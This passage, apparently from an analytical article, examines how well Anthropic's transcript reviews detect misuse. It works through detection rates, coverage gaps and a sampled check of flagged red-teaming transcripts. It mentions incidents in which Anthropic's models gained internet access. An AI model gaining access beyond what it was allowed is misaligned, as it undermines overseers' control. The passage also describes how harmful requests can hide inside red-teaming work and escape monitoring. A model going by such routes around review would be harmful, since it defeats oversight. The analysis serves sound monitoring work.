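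Anthropic could measure r by adding test transcripts with known disguises to the material and repeating the review. Another of its searches illustrates what such a test can show. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages for incidents in which its models had gained access to the internet, and found all four incidents it already knew about. If the scan detected each incident independently, finding all four implies with 95% confidence that r was at least 47% for incidents like these. A contractor who hides a harmful purpose could be much harder to detect than a model that connects to a website.

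An earlier version of that search missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts. This matters for the contractor review because r is zero for anything outside the searched material, however good the reviewing model is. Anthropic says that discovering the gap on the contractor platforms makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so a harmful request from one looks like ordinary work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job before April 2026. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and found none that were harmful. Even if they could recognise every harmful transcript, that result is consistent with up to 34 among the 378. If the model flagged only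 half of the harmful red-teaming transcripts, 34 flagged would mean about 68 in total. Reading the other 348 would take 58 hours at ten minutes each.
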